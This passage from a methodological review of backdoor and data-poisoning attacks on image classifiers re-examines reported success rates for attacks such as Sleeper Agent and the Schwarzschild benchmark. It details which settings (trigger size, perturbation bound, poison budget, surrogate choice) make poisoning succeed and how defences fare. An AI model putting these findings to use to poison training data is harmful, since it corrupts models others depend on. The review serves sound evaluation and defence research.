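The visibility of the trigger also changes the success rate. To make the poisoned images less suspicious, Tsipras and colleagues trained victim models on a faint four-corner pattern that shifted pixel values by only 16 out of 255. They tested each model with both the faint pattern and the full black-and-white one. Wherever the faint pattern succeeded on more than 20% of images, the full pattern succeeded on nearly all of them. The same model can therefore score just over 20% or close to 100%, depending on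 which version of the trigger the evaluator adds to the test images.

### Where the wording is stronger than the numbers

Schwarzschild and colleagues write that success rates are "highly class pair dependent" and change dramatically when the pairs are chosen at random. They tested this on the two attacks without triggers, using the class pair each attack's inventors had favoured.

| Attack | Fixed pair | Success on fixed pair | Success on random pairs | Gap in standard errors |
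|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | airplane to be labelled frog | 80% | 92% | 2.5 |
| Convex polytope | frog to be labelled ship | 83% | 88% | 1.0 |

Chance would produce a gap of 2.5 standard errors about one time in 75, so the feature-collision result suggests a real difference. The convex-polytope result is ordinary noise. Neither gap is large, and in both cases the inventors' preferred class pair scored lower than random pairs, so it hadn't inflated their results.

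The fixed-pair experiment is also a weak test of how much the choice of pair matters. It compares one pair with the average of all pairs, and a pair can be near the average while others are far above and below it. Tsipras and colleagues provide better evidence that classes matter, because they trained and scored victims separately for every target class. With 75 distorted images, the attack's success rate passed 50% for only half of the classes. Random sampling of pairs is good practice in any case.

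Other claims in the paper hold for some of the four attacks and not for the rest. One concerns the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights during training. Schwarzschild and colleagues found victims trained with SGD, the more common choice for image classifiers, significantly harder to poison than those trained with ADAM. With augmentation and normalization in place, convex polytope did fall from 37% under ADAM to 12% under SGD. Feature collision rose from 42% to 51%, a difference small enough to be chance. (The paper's main text gives 19.09% instead of 12%, a figure that 100 yes-or-no trials cannot produce.)

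The 2021 benchmark paper also reports that a tighter perturbation bound of 8/255 significantly weakens every attack. The success rate of feature collision fell from 92% to 7%, and that of the clean-label backdoor fell from 86% to 10%. But convex polytope lost only 8 points and the hidden-trigger attack 3, and neither drop is clearly more than noise at 100 trials.

The benchmark's most confusing claim is that attacks designed for transfer learning do better when the victim network is pretrained and fine-tuned on different data. The original tests used overlapping data for the two stages. Schwarzschild and colleagues instead used ResNet-18 networks pretrained on CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned them on CIFAR-10, which has none of CIFAR-100's hundred classes.

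| Attack | Baseline | ResNet-18 victim, original design | ResNet-18 victim, pretrained on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 92% | 4% | 16% |
| Convex polytope | 88% | 88% | 100% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 86% | 80% | 2% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 59% | 18% | 25% |

Only convex polytope improved on its baseline. The claim makes sense only in comparison with the middle column, where the victim is already a ResNet-18, and even then the hidden-trigger attack's gain of 7 points is little more than one standard error. The same table shows much more clearly that changing the network from an AlexNet variant to a ResNet-18 reduced the hidden-trigger attack's success by more than two thirds.

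### One percent of a small dataset and of a large one

Researchers usually state a poison budget as a percentage of the training set. Schwarzschild and colleagues kept it at 1% while increasing the training set from 500 images to all 50,000.

| Training images | Poisoned images | Feature collision | Convex polytope | Clean-label backdoor | Hidden-trigger backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 | 46% | 100% | 6% | 26% |
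| 5,000 | 50 | 63% | 88% | 10% | 50% |
| 20,000 | 200 | 76% | 76% | 4% | 56% |
| 30,000 | 300 | 72% | 55% | 30% | 59% |
| 40,000 | 400 | 80% | 43% | 68% | 62% |
| 50,000 | 500 | 78% | 26% | 92% | 53% |

As the paper reports, the four attacks taken together show no consistent trend as the training set grows, but most of them show a clear one individually. Convex polytope declines steadily, while the clean-label backdoor barely works up to 20,000 images and then climbs to 92%. Convex polytope looks like the strongest attack and the clean-label backdoor like a failure with 500 training images, but the order is reversed with 50,000, even though the attacker altered 1% of the data both times.

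The unrounded percentages show that most of the columns are based on about 50 trials, not 100. For instance, the clean-label score of 10% is 9.80% in the original table, or 5 successes out of 51. Standard errors are therefore around 7 points for mid-range scores. Feature collision's small changes could be noise, but the opposite movements of convex polytope and the clean-label backdoor are far too large to be explained this way.

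The experiment can't separate the effect of the number of poisoned images from the effect of training set size, because both grow together. A separate test kept the training set at 2,500 images and the feature extractor frozen, and raised only the number of poisoned images. In the white-box setting, the success rate of feature collision rose from 16% with 25 poisoned images to 93% with 250. Even with the larger budget, the hidden-trigger attack reached only 10% and the clean-label backdoor 1%. A paper should report the number of poisoned images, their percentage of the training set, and the size of that set. Experiments on pretraining also raise the question of whether the number or the percentage matters.

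### The benchmark's rules and scores

The final benchmark replaces these varied designs with common rules. On CIFAR-10, they are as follows:

- The attacker may change each pixel value of a poisoned image by at most 8/255.
- A backdoor may use any 5×5 patch.
- A fixed random seed determines 100 set-ups, each with its own attacked image and images to poison, and every attack faces the same 100.
- In the transfer test, the victim has a frozen feature extractor pretrained on CIFAR-100 and trains its last layer on 2,500 images, 25 of them poisoned.
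- In the from-scratch test, the victim trains on 50,000 images, 500 of them poisoned.
- Victims use normalization and augmentation.

In the white-box transfer test, the attacker has the victim's own ResNet-18. The black-box score is the average over victims with two other architectures, VGG11 and MobileNetV2. The from-scratch score is the average over all three architectures. All attacks share the same set-ups, which makes comparisons fairer because no attack can benefit from an easier draw of images.

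The official benchmark page of Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues lists these CIFAR-10 scores and adds two later attacks. One is Bullseye Polytope, which refines convex polytope, and the other is Witches' Brew, which also uses no trigger.

| Attack | White-box transfer | Black-box transfer | From scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22.0% | 7.0% | 1.3% |
| Convex polytope | 33.0% | 7.0% | 0.7% |
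| Bullseye Polytope | 85.0% | 8.5% | 2.3% |
| Witches' Brew | – | – | 26.0% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 5.0% | 6.5% | 1.0% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 10.0% | 9.5% | 1.7% |

The hidden-trigger attack's average when training from scratch is printed as 2.67%, but the three scores behind it (0%, 4% and 1%) average 1.67%. The white-box scores also differ in the paper's appendix, which lists 2.0% instead of 10.0% for the hidden-trigger attack and 16.0% instead of 22.0% for feature collision. Anyone quoting a benchmark score should therefore say which table it comes from.

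Both backdoors essentially failed when the model was trained from scratch. A ResNet-18 trained this way on clean data classifies about 95% of test images correctly, so ordinary mistakes would give a success rate of about 0.6%. Success rates of 1% or 2% from a few hundred trials are hard to distinguish from 0.6%.

Schwarzschild and colleagues conclude that many of these methods "do not pose a practical threat", though they expect stronger ones to follow. The benchmark is a harsher test of the clean-label backdoor than it may appear. Its perturbation bound applies to the poisoned image with its patch, so the training images can carry only a very faint trigger. The trigger must also fit into one 5×5 square, which rules out the known remedy for augmentation, placing copies in all four corners. In Tsipras and colleagues' own tests with augmentation, the attack succeeded from about 300 poisoned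 images, fewer than the benchmark allows. However, they used a four-corner pattern twice as strong as the benchmark's bound permits, with a different kind of limit on the distortion. The benchmark's low scores are therefore sound evidence about attacks that follow its rules, but much weaker evidence about what an attacker could do by breaking them.

### Training from scratch against transfer

Several results in the benchmark show that training the victim from scratch can make an attack easier, even though the hidden-trigger attack collapsed on newly trained networks. Without augmentation, the clean-label backdoor succeeded in 86% of trials against a victim trained from scratch, but in only 2% against one pretrained on CIFAR-100. This attack works only if the victim learns the patch as a useful feature, which a network can do more easily while its features are still forming. Adding augmentation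 and normalization cut the from-scratch success rate to 1%, so knowing that a victim was trained from scratch is not enough to predict the success rate.

The other exception is Bullseye Polytope on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes. It scored 44% from scratch and 10.5% in black-box transfer. The from-scratch figure has a standard error of 9.93 points, which by the formula corresponds to only 25 trials, but the gap is more than three times that error. The from-scratch victims all used one architecture (VGG16 according to the paper, VGG11 according to Schwarzschild and colleagues' benchmark page), so the two tests differ in more than their starting weights. On CIFAR-10 the same attack did worse from scratch, at 2.3% against 8.5%.

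White-box transfer was easier than training from scratch for every attack tested both ways, on both datasets. Much of that advantage disappears when the attacker lacks the victim's exact weights, even if the architecture is the same. The earlier version of Schwarzschild and colleagues' paper included a grey-box test, in which the victim was a second ResNet-18 pretrained on the same data as the attacker's. Convex polytope succeeded 24% of the time against the attacker's own network, 7% against the second ResNet-18 and 4.5% against other architectures.

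## Sleeper Agent: random class pairs, all source images and training from scratch

Sleeper Agent is a hidden-trigger attack on image classifiers that Souri and colleagues presented at NeurIPS in 2022. They designed it to work on victim models trained from scratch, a test that both backdoors in the 2021 benchmark had failed. It is unrelated to the 2024 "sleeper agents" paper, which concerns language models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears and is the subject of *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*.

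Souri and colleagues argue for training victims from scratch partly on practical grounds. People who build real applications often train their own networks. The attacker they have in mind posts altered pictures online, where a victim later collects them as training data. This attacker doesn't know the victim's weights, architecture or training procedure.

Sleeper Agent also tests every patched source-class image in the validation set, because it considers that average crucial for a reliable evaluation. This concern comes from the method's origins in attacks without triggers, which often failed when the attacker wanted to change the labels of several images at once. Such an attack can look excellent if the evaluator checks only the image it was made for, but a backdoor has to work on images the attacker has never seen.

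The main experiments are grey-box tests, which are easier for the attacker than this scenario. The best-known scores therefore measure how well the attack works when the attacker has guessed the architecture correctly.

### An optimisation problem with training inside it

The attacker has to solve one optimisation problem that contains another. Write δ for the changes to the training images, θ for the network's weights, and ℓ for the loss, a number that is high when the network's output disagrees with a label. As before, *T(x)* is an image with the trigger and *t* is the target class. The attacker wants

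$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\ell(f_{\theta(\delta)}(T(x)),\,t)\big] \quad\text{where}\quad \theta(\delta)\in\arg\min_{\theta}\sum_i \ell(f_{\theta}(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i)$$

The left expression is the attacker's objective, averaged over source-class images *x*. The attacker wants the trained model to label these images *t* when they carry the patch. The right expression is the victim's training, which fits the weights to the poisoned images and their correct labels *yᵢ*. Each change δᵢ must stay within the perturbation bound and is zero for every image outside the poison budget.

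The attacker's problem is manageable when the feature extractor is frozen, because nearly all of the model's weights θ stay the same whatever perturbation δ the attacker chooses. Training from scratch makes the problem harder, because every weight then depends on δ.

Training each CIFAR-10 victim model took 80 passes through 50,000 images in batches of 128, or about 31,000 weight updates. To calculate exactly how altering one pixel affects the finished model, the attacker would have to trace its influence through every update, which Souri and colleagues call intractable for deep networks.

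Sleeper Agent uses an approximation called gradient matching, which scores the poison by the direction in which it would push a surrogate model's weights in a single training step. A poison that pushes one set of weights in a useful direction may not work on a victim trained for 31,000 updates from a different random start. A low value of the attacker's objective is therefore not evidence of success, and the success rate has to be measured on newly trained victims.

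Souri and colleagues also raised the attack's success rate by periodically retraining the surrogate on the poisoned data, so that it more closely resembled a real victim model. The attack succeeded on 63.49% of patched source images when the surrogate had learned only from clean data, and on 85.27% with retraining.

### Success is not one minus accuracy

The main CIFAR-10 tests used an 8×8 patch, a bound of 16/255 and 500 poisoned images, all from the target class. These images make up 1% of the training set and 10% of the target class. Each column below shows the average of 24 runs with randomly drawn class pairs. MobileNetV2 and VGG11 are image classifiers with very different designs from ResNet-18.

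| | ResNet-18 | MobileNetV2 | VGG11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all unpatched images, clean model | 92.31% | 88.19% | 89.00% |
| Accuracy on all unpatched images, poisoned model | 92.16% | 88.03% | 88.70% |
| Accuracy on unpatched source images, poisoned model | 91.50% | 87.79% | 89.45% |
| Accuracy on patched source images, poisoned model | 12.96% | 21.09% | 17.97% |
| Attack success rate | 85.27% ± 5.90 | 72.92% ± 6.09 | 75.15% ± 5.40 |

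The poison lowered the victim models' overall accuracy by at most 0.3 points. Accuracy on unpatched source images fell by about one point compared with clean models, so the attacked class wasn't seriously damaged either.

The poisoned ResNet-18 models classified 12.96% of patched source images correctly and 85.27% as the target class, which is the success rate. They put the other 1.77% in other wrong classes. For VGG11, the share in other wrong classes is 6.88%. Measuring success as 100% minus accuracy would count these errors as successes and put ResNet-18 and VGG11 five points apart instead of ten.

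The error grows as the attack weakens. Souri and colleagues also varied the number of poisoned images. The last column of this table is calculated by subtraction.

| Poisoned images | Patched source images still correct | Attack success rate | Other wrong classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 61.04% | 24.71% | 14.25% |
| 100 | 40.07% | 49.76% | 10.17% |
| 250 | 22.77% | 72.48% | 4.75% |
| 400 | 15.88% | 81.44% | 2.68% |
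| 500 | 12.96% | 85.27% | 1.77% |

With 50 poisoned images, one minus accuracy would be 38.96%, more than 1.5 times the true success rate. The poisoned models misclassified about 7% of source images without a patch, so ordinary mistakes probably account for part of the difference. The patch may cause the rest by covering the object or by changing the model's output enough to cause an error but not enough to produce the target class.

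(The published table labels the row for 400 images as 0.6% of the training set. Four hundred out of 50,000 is 0.8%, so either the count or the percentage is a slip.)

The results are too noisy to rank the three architectures. ResNet-18 scored 12 points above MobileNetV2, but the standard error of that difference is 8.5 points if the two sets of runs are independent. A paired comparison on the same class pairs could rank them with far fewer runs.

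### What 24,000 test images are worth

Souri and colleagues repeated the ResNet-18 test with a new random patch for every run, and the success rate averaged 82.05% ± 5.80 over 24 runs. The 5.80 is a standard error, and multiplying it by √24 gives a standard deviation of about 28 points between runs.

Scores with an average of 82%, a spread of 28 points and a ceiling of 100% can't be distributed symmetrically. Twenty runs at 95% and four at 20%, for example, would give an average of 82.5% and a spread of 28.5 points. The actual scores probably followed a similar pattern, since Souri and colleagues describe outcomes ranging from low success to nearly all patched images being misclassified. If so, the average describes individual victims poorly, because each is either thoroughly compromised or mostly unaffected.

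To find how much information the 24,000 predictions behind this average carry (about 1,000 per run), ask how many independent predictions would produce the same standard error:

$$n=\frac{p(1-p)}{\text{SE}^2}=\frac{0.8205\times 0.1795}{0.0580^2}\approx 44$$

A run that tests one image gives one independent prediction, so the 24 whole-class runs are as precise as 44 single-image runs, or about 1.8 single-image runs per whole-class run.

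The other 23,956 predictions added so little because the images in a run share a model. If a run tests *m* images, the variance of its score is

$$V+\frac{W}{m}$$

where *V* is the variance of the true success rates from run to run and *W* is the average variance of a single prediction within a run. The published figures imply that *V* is about 0.081 and *W* about 0.067. More images reduce only the second term.

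| Images tested per run | Standard error over 24 runs | Value of each run in single-image runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.8 points | 1.0 |
| 10 | 6.0 points | 1.7 |
| 100 | 5.8 points | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 5.8 points | 1.8 |

Ten images per run would have given almost as precise an estimate as a thousand, but doubling the number of runs to 48 would reduce the standard error to about 4.1 points.

Testing the whole class is still sensible, because it costs little and makes the spread visible, which single-image runs can't do.

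Souri and colleagues attribute the large variance to the class pairs, since some classes contain very large objects that may dominate the image even with the patch in place. That is plausible, but each run used both a new class pair and new starting weights, so the experiment can't separate their effects. To do so, they would have needed to train several victim models for each pair.

The patch picture is not a major cause of the spread. Every run in the main test used the same patch, yet the spread was 5.90 × √24, or about 29 points, almost the same as when each run used a new patch.

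### Two scores for VGG11

A separate experiment compared Sleeper Agent with the hidden-trigger attack of Saha and colleagues and with the clean-label backdoor. All three attacks used the same randomly drawn class pairs, a 1% budget and a bound of 16/255. Souri and colleagues trained the victim models from scratch and tested them on 1,000 patched source images. The last row repeats the scores from the main test.

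| Attack | ResNet-18 | MobileNetV2 | VGG11 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-trigger attack | 3.50% | 3.76% | 5.02% | 4.09% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 2.78% | 3.50% | 4.70% | 3.66% |
| Sleeper Agent | 78.84% | 75.96% | 86.60% | 80.47% |
| Sleeper Agent, main test | 85.27% | 72.92% | 75.15% | 77.78% |

The two older attacks average about 4%, in line with their near-total failure in the 2021 benchmark when victims were trained from scratch. The gap of more than 75 points is too large for sampling error to explain. However, Souri and colleagues tested the clean-label backdoor under two disadvantages that were also present in the benchmark. They made its trigger much fainter to keep within the bound, and they trained victims on randomly flipped and cropped images. The comparison is fair for an attacker who must hide the trigger, but it doesn't measure the older method at its best.

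The table gives two success rates for Sleeper Agent on VGG11, 75.15% and 86.60%, at the same poison budget and perturbation bound. A new draw of class pairs could explain the difference. The published standard error for 75.15% is 5.40 points, and none is published for 86.60%. If the two errors were similar and the draws were independent, the difference of 11.45 points would have a standard error of about 7.6 points. A gap that large, 1.5 standard errors, would occur by chance roughly one time in seven. With three architectures to compare, at least one such gap would occur about a third of the time.

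The results for the other two architectures fit this explanation. ResNet-18 scored about 6 points lower in the comparison than in the main test, MobileNetV2 scored 3 points higher, and the averages over all three architectures differ by less than 3 points. If a change in procedure had made the attack stronger overall, the ResNet-18 score should have risen too. This doesn't prove that class pairs caused the gap, since new starting weights could also contribute, but no more unusual explanation is needed.

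The scores in an earlier version of the paper are harder to explain. In the same comparison, Sleeper Agent scored 50.72%, 58.21% and 57.86%, averaging 55.59%. All three scores are well below the main results, which are the same in both versions. The ResNet-18 score falls short by about 35 points, or four standard errors, which unlucky class pairs can't plausibly explain. Souri and colleagues suggested at the time that the difference might come from saving the poisoned images and loading them into the benchmark.

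The final version has the higher scores and omits that remark, but the scores of the two older attacks are the same in both versions. If Sleeper Agent is quoted at 56% in one place and 80% in another, the two figures may come from different versions of the same table.

### When the attacker guesses the wrong architecture

The black-box tests more closely match an attack by someone who knows nothing about the victim's network. Souri and colleagues prepared the poison on one or more surrogates and tested it on victims with a different architecture. ResNet-34 is a deeper relative of ResNet-18.

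| Surrogates | Retrained on poisoned data | ResNet-18 victim | MobileNetV2 victim | VGG11 victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, same architecture as the victim | yes | 85.27% | 72.92% | 75.15% |
| One ResNet-18 | yes | – | 29.10% | 31.96% |
| Two MobileNetV2, two ResNet-34 | no | 70.30% | – | 46.48% |
| Four, victim's architecture excluded | no | 63.11% | 42.40% | 55.28% |
| Six, victim's architecture included | no | 68.46% | 67.28% | 85.37% |

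When the attacker prepared the poison on one architecture and the victim trained another, the success rate fell by more than half. Preparing the poison on several architectures recovered much of the loss, presumably because the poison then depends less on the peculiarities of any one network. The last row of the table is not a black-box test, since the attacker's set includes the victim's architecture.

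For ResNet-18, the table makes not knowing the architecture look more harmful to the attack than it was. The drop from 85.27% to 63.11% combines two changes, because Souri and colleagues retrained the surrogate only in the first test. Without retraining, four ResNet-18 surrogates gave a success rate of 74.81% against a ResNet-18 victim. The black-box scores of 70.30% and 63.11% are only about 5 and 12 points lower, and they were published without standard errors, so it's unclear whether either gap is real. There is no matching test without retraining for MobileNetV2 or VGG11, so the same correction isn't possible for them.

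Results can also differ between the two directions of transfer. Poison prepared on ResNet-18 succeeded against VGG11 31.96% of the time, while poison prepared on VGG11 succeeded against ResNet-18 57.47% of the time. A paper that reports one black-box number should therefore name both networks. (Some of the averages printed with these results are also slightly off. The two scores in the second row average 30.53%, not the published 29.86%, so the individual scores are safer to quote.)

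### ImageNet and the meaning of 0.05%

On ImageNet, Souri and colleagues used a 30×30 patch, a bound of 16/255 and a poison budget of 0.05%. The success rate was 44.00% ± 6.73 for ResNet-18 victims and 41.00% ± 3.31 for MobileNetV2 victims. Random guessing among a thousand classes would pick the target class 0.1% of the time, so chance does not explain these rates.

Success rates on ImageNet are lower than on CIFAR-10, but that doesn't show that ImageNet models are harder to attack, because the attack settings also differed. On ImageNet, the patch covered a smaller share of the image, the surrogate went through two rounds of retraining instead of four, and the poisoning budget was a twentieth as large in percentage terms.

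The 0.05% figure for ImageNet is misleading because, measured against the target class, the attacker had a larger budget than on CIFAR-10. Souri and colleagues equate 0.05% with 500 images, the same number as in the main CIFAR-10 test, where it was a tenth of the class. An ImageNet class has at most 1,300 training images, so an attacker who takes all 500 from the target class alters more than a third of it.

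The success rate depends heavily on which classes the altered images come from. In another CIFAR-10 test, Souri and colleagues altered images from all ten classes instead of only the target class. With the same 1% budget, the success rate was 41.90%, about half the usual figure, and tripling the budget raised it to 66.51%. Researchers therefore need to report which classes the attacker may alter as well as how many images.

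An earlier version of the paper also includes ImageNet tests with the budget doubled to 0.10%, which made no visible difference. The success rate went from 22.00% to 23.25% without retraining and from 44.00% to 41.00% with it, although the last figure has a standard error of 14.45 points. Souri and colleagues credit their method of choosing which images to alter, which let them keep a high success rate while altering fewer images. But cutting the budget to 250 images lowered the rate to 27.33%, and tightening the bound to 8/255 lowered it to 28.00%.

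The reported drop in clean accuracy is larger on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, but the poison may not be the cause. Accuracy falls from 69.76% for the clean ResNet-18 to 67.84% for the poisoned ones, and by over 3 points for MobileNetV2. The clean figures for both architectures match the published accuracies of pretrained networks in torchvision, a standard software library, and Souri and colleagues used those networks as the starting point for preparing the poison. If the clean models are those networks, they were trained differently from the victims, which could explain the drop.

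### Patch size, picture and position

Souri and colleagues tested three patch sizes on ImageNet and two on CIFAR-10, all with ResNet-18.

| Dataset | Patch | Share of the image | Perturbation bound | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 25×25 | 1.25% | 16/255 | 38.00% |
| ImageNet | 30×30 | 1.79% | 16/255 | 44.00% |
| ImageNet | 45×45 | 4.04% | 16/255 | 50.50% |
| ImageNet | 25×25 | 1.25% | 24/255 | 52.00% |
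| CIFAR-10 | 6×6 | 3.52% | 20/255 | 64.78% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8×8 | 6.25% | 16/255 | 85.27% |

With the bound fixed at 16/255, the ImageNet success rate rises with patch size, as one would expect, from 38% to 44% to 50.5%. More than tripling the patch's area added 12.5 points. The rate also rises in tests without retraining, from 22.00% with the 30×30 patch to 27.20% with the 45×45 one. The evidence is still thin. Only the 44% has a published standard error, 6.73 points. If the other two scores were about as uncertain and came from independent runs, the gap between the smallest and largest patch would be only 1.3 standard errors.

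The bound on changes to the training images mattered at least as much as the patch size. With the smallest patch, raising the bound from 16/255 to 24/255 gave a success rate of 52%, slightly higher than the largest patch achieved at the original bound. An attacker can therefore make up for a smaller patch by making larger changes to the training images, so a success rate quoted with only the patch size or only the bound is incomplete.

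The CIFAR-10 comparison can't isolate the effect of patch size, because Souri and colleagues gave the smaller patch a looser bound, which normally helps the attacker. With the 8×8 patch, the success rate rose each time they loosened the bound, from 37% at 8/255 to 56% at 10/255, 63% at 12/255, 78% at 14/255 and 85% at 16/255. The standard errors range from about 6 to 9 points.

The 6×6 patch scored 20 points lower despite its advantage, so the effect of size alone is probably larger than 20 points. Measuring how much larger would require testing both patches at the same bound.

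At 8/255, the limit in the 2021 benchmark, Sleeper Agent's success rate is 37%, less than half its headline figure. This is still far above the 1% to 2% that older backdoors achieved in the benchmark when models were trained from scratch. But the benchmark's 5×5 patch is much smaller than Sleeper Agent's 8×8 patch, so 37% is not an estimate of its success rate under the benchmark's rules.

The picture on the patch seems to matter little for this attack. The success rate was 85.27% in the main test, which used a patch from Saha and colleagues, and 82.05% with a new random patch in each run. This difference of 3 points has a standard error of about 8, so the data don't establish Souri and colleagues' conclusion that the choice of patch does not affect the success rate. The comparison could easily have missed a real effect of 10 points, but it would certainly have revealed a drop like the clean-label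 backdoor's, from 86% to 2% after a change of picture.

Position had a clearer effect. In a weaker version of the attack, the success rate was 19.25% ± 3.01 with the patch fixed in the bottom-right corner and 33.95% ± 4.57 with the patch at random positions. The gap is 2.7 standard errors, which chance would produce less than 1% of the time. Saha and colleagues kept their CIFAR-10 patch in the lower right corner, so the two sets of experiments aren't equivalent even though both use the same 8×8 patch. The 85.27% comes from random positions, and the stronger version of the attack that produced it has no published score for a fixed corner.

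### Defences and the missing baseline

Souri and colleagues also tested defences against the attack. Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering flag suspicious training images, which the victim removes before training again from scratch. DPSGD limits how much any single image can influence training. Mixup trains the network on blends of two images. An earlier version of the paper reports ten runs for each defence, seeded in the same way, and includes a row without any defence.

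| Defence | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.20% ± 10.49 | 91.92% |
| Spectral Signatures | 37.17% ± 10.10 | 89.94% |
| Activation Clustering | 15.17% ± 5.38 | 72.38% |
| DPSGD | 13.14% ± 4.49 | 70.00% |
| Mixup | 69.75% ± 10.77 | 91.32% |

The final version keeps the four defence scores but drops the row without a defence, so readers will compare those scores with the 85.27% from the main test. Spectral Signatures then appears to cut the success rate by 48 points, but the drop within its own experiment was 16. Mixup appears to weaken the attack by about 15 points, but in the same set of runs the attack's success rate was 17 points higher with mixup than without it.

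The undefended score of 53.20% is surprisingly low. It is about 32 points, or 2.7 standard errors, below the main result, which is a large gap to arise by chance alone. It is also close to the 50.72% for ResNet-18 victims in the earlier version's comparison with older attacks, so the two low figures may have the same cause.

Sleeper Agent uses a different definition of success for STRIP, a defence that screens images when the finished model is in use. The attack succeeds only if the model assigns a patched image to the target class and STRIP fails to flag it. The resulting 62.68% is a reasonable measure of what gets past the defence, but it is not the share of patched images that the model misclassifies, so a table that lists it beside ordinary attack success rates should state the extra condition.

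## Experiments that vary the size and strength of the trigger

The patch-size tests described so far tried only two or three sizes each, and some changed other settings at the same time. In *SoK*, Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023) ran a much larger set of experiments. They trained models for every combination of poison budget and the size, position and colour of a plain square patch to see how these factors interact.

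### A grid of sizes, positions, colours and budgets

The attacks were label-flipped, on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, against four image classifiers (AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-152). The patch came in three sizes, was black, white or green, and sat in one of the four corners or in the middle. The poison budget ranged from 0.5% to 2% of the training set. Abad and colleagues repeated each experiment five times to reduce the effect of randomness in training. (Their total of 11,120 poisoned models seems to count green patches on MNIST, which they left out because its images have no colour. The design they describe comes to 9,920.)

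Abad and colleagues used transfer learning for all the victim models. They took pretrained networks and froze everything except the last layer and the batch-normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside the network. AlexNet barely learned the backdoor this way, so they retrained its last three layers.

Patch sizes are given as a percentage of the image's width and height, which makes the patches sound larger than they are. The images were also enlarged to suit the networks, so the same percentage means a different number of pixels on each dataset.

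| Patch width as a share of image width | Share of the image's area | MNIST, 64×64 | CIFAR-10, 128×128 | TinyImageNet, 224×224 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.16% | 2.6 pixels wide | 5.1 pixels wide | 9.0 pixels wide |
| 6% | 0.36% | 3.8 pixels wide | 7.7 pixels wide | 13.4 pixels wide |
| 8% | 0.64% | 5.1 pixels wide | 10.2 pixels wide | 17.9 pixels wide |

The largest patch takes up 0.64% of the image's area, less than a 3×3 patch takes up in an ordinary CIFAR-10 image. Abad and colleagues write that their sizes cover most of those in the literature, but their survey of earlier attacks lists the 8×8 patch of Saha and colleagues as 6%, which is also a share of the area.

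Patch size affected the success rate more than the poison budget did. With a black patch in the bottom-right corner and 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, widening the patch from 6% to 8% of the image raised the success rate on ResNet from 40% to over 90%. On MNIST, AlexNet's success rate was about 10% with the two smaller patches and up to 80% with the largest. When the patch was large, changing the poison budget made almost no difference.

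The largest patch has four times the area of the smallest, and the poison budget also varies by a factor of four, which makes it fairer to compare their effects. But the budget has little effect with large patches partly because success rates are already near 100%. With small patches, Abad and colleagues found that a larger budget could raise the success rate drastically.

No patch position or colour worked best on every dataset. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, small patches worked worse in the middle than in the corners, while on TinyImageNet the attack mostly failed unless the patch was in the middle. Black patches did poorly in the corners of MNIST images because those corners are already black, so a black patch changes almost nothing in the image even though it covers the same area as a white one.

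Abad and colleagues also conclude that backdoors are easier to plant when the victim trains from scratch, but their experiments don't test this. They started with a pretrained AlexNet and unfroze its layers step by step. The attack began to work once they had unfrozen the last three layers, which shows that training more layers helped. This is consistent with a label-flipped attack, which works only if the victim learns the patch.

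### Patch size is two settings

"Patch size" can mean the size of the patch in training or at test time, and most experiments use the same size for both. Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025) varied the two separately in *Revisiting Training-Inference Trigger Intensity in Backdoor Attacks*. For each trigger, they trained models at nine strengths and tested every model at all nine, giving 81 combinations. Strength meant the width of the patch for some triggers and opacity, from 0 (invisible) to 1 (solid), for others.

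They did this for seven attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-10, the road-sign collection GTSRB and the face collection CelebA. The attacked model was usually a ResNet-18, and they poisoned 5% of the training set, or 10% for CelebA. This table shows some of the CIFAR-10 success rates for a patch with a picture of a bomb.

| Patch in training | Tested with 4×4 | Tested with 6×6 | Tested with 8×8 | Tested with 10×10 |
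|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 72.16% | 82.29% | 79.85% | 73.06% |
| 6×6 | 55.04% | 91.62% | 93.95% | 92.48% |
| 8×8 | 20.33% | 85.28% | 95.78% | 96.42% |
| 10×10 | 15.10% | 64.34% | 94.55% | 97.78% |

When the training and test patches are the same size, larger patches work better, and the success rate rises from 72% to 98%. But if the attacker can only use a 4×4 patch at test time, training with a larger one lowers the rate from 72% to 15%. An 8×8 patch at test time gives about 95% whether the training patch was 6×6, 8×8 or 10×10. Patch size can change the success rate by more than 50 points, and a paper that reports only one size doesn't show this.

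The opacity of the training trigger also affects the success rate. On CIFAR-10, a square patch at half opacity succeeded on almost 100% of test images when the model had trained on patches at opacity 0.3, but on only 46% when it had trained on solid patches. Lin and colleagues call this overfitting to the stronger trigger. They found that the activity of the neurons most involved in the backdoor differed more clearly between triggered and clean images when the test trigger was stronger, but less clearly when the model had trained on stronger triggers.

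One way to picture this is as a threshold. A model trained on faint triggers has to respond to a small signal, so a stronger signal of the same kind also activates the backdoor. A model trained only on solid triggers can have a higher threshold, which a faint trigger doesn't reach.

The threshold also depends on the poison budget. With 5% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, a square patch at opacity 0.2 in both training and testing had a success rate of 13%. In a separate experiment with 10% poisoned, the same patch reached 82%. Neither figure has an error bar, and random variation between training runs may matter a great deal when a trigger is barely strong enough to learn. Still, the gap suggests that neither budget nor trigger strength is always more important, because a larger budget can make a weak trigger effective but adds little to a strong one.

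An average over test strengths can hide complete failure. Lin and colleagues report a single-opacity attack that averaged 84.67% over the test opacities but scored only 10.61% at the worst one. Mixing two opacities in the training data raised the worst score to as much as 92.77%. (Their abstract credits this to opacities 1.0 and 0.1, but their table of results gives it to 0.7 and 0.1, and 66.98% to the other pair.)

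### Reading a score of 10%

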